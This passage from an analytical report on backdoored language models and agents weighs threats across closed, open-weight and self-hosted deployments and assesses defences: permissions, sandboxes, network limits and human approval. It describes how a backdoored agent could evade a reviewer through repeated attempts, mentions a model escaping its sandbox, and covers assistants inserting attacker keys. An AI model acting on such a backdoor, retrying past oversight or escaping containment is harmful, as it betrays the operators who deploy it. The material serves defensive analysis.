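The argument from access is strongest for closed services, where customers can only send text. They can't edit the weights or steer the activations, and text probably can't reproduce the exact internal states that steering creates, though it may bring out the same behaviour. Poisoned web text, contractors, insiders and intruders are still threats. Companies that train their own models can respond to these better than most, because they have the training data and earlier checkpoints. But a change to a central checkpoint would affect every customer at once, and customers couldn't check for it because they have no file to hash. They have to trust that the operator hasn't altered or steered the model.

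With open weights, whether the need for access limits the threat depends on the kind of harm. It is no barrier to someone stripping the safeguards from their own copy. For people worried about receiving a backdoored model, the source of the file matters most. A copy that matches the original developer's published hash carries only the risks of that developer's own training and security. Renamed copies, fine-tuned variants, adapters and tools from unknown publishers add further risks, and are the files a stranger can most easily alter.

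The argument that the need for access limits the threat is weakest for self-hosted agents. When a company downloads a model and gives it access to its files and command line, the model's publisher gains a possible route into the company's network and may have no easier one. The company may also lack the staff to examine the weights. However, it has more control than the customer of a closed service, because it can choose the checkpoint, compare it with its declared base model and decide what the agent may do.

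### What limited permissions and human approval contain

Pogorelec lists four measures that Microsoft recommends for agents. The operator should grant only the permissions the agent needs, run its code in an isolated sandbox, restrict outbound network traffic and require a person to approve high-impact actions. These measures lower *u*, the chance that nothing blocks the result, whether the harmful command comes from altered weights, steering or injected text, though they don't remove a backdoor. An operator who adopts them against prompt injection therefore also reduces the risk from backdoors without further measures.

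Permissions limit what a triggered agent can reach. An agent that can't read a password file can't send it to anyone, however reliable the backdoor is. Network restrictions can stop the Lazarus demonstration by blocking the agent's attempt to download a program from an unapproved address. They do less against an agent that already has an approved way to send information out, such as publishing code or emailing customers.

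A sandbox keeps a malicious program away from the rest of the company's systems, as long as the program can't escape. The Hugging Face incident began with a model leaving its sandbox. A sandbox also doesn't make the agent's work safe to use elsewhere. If a coding agent writes a flawed program inside the sandbox and a developer copies it into a product, the product will contain the flaw.

Human approval works when a person can tell that a command is out of place. A request to upload passwords during a spelling correction should stand out, but a command to download software looks normal while the agent is setting up a computer. The most effective of Hu's backdoors was tested in that kind of task. Approval also works only for actions the operator has classed as high-impact.

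The protection a reviewer provides also depends on what the operator does after a command is blocked. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of malicious commands. If the operator blocks each one but lets the agent continue, a backdoored agent that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the operator stops the agent and investigates after the first blocked command, that chance falls to 10%, because the agent can make a second attempt only if the first got through.

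Some harmful outputs involve no suspicious action. An image filter needs no permissions to label a banned picture safe, and a coding assistant needs only its permission to write code to put a key the attacker knows into a program. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* recommends treating all of a model's output as untrusted and assessing its code carefully before running it. The image filter's operator would need a check that doesn't rely on the same model, such as human review of a random sample of the images the filter passes.
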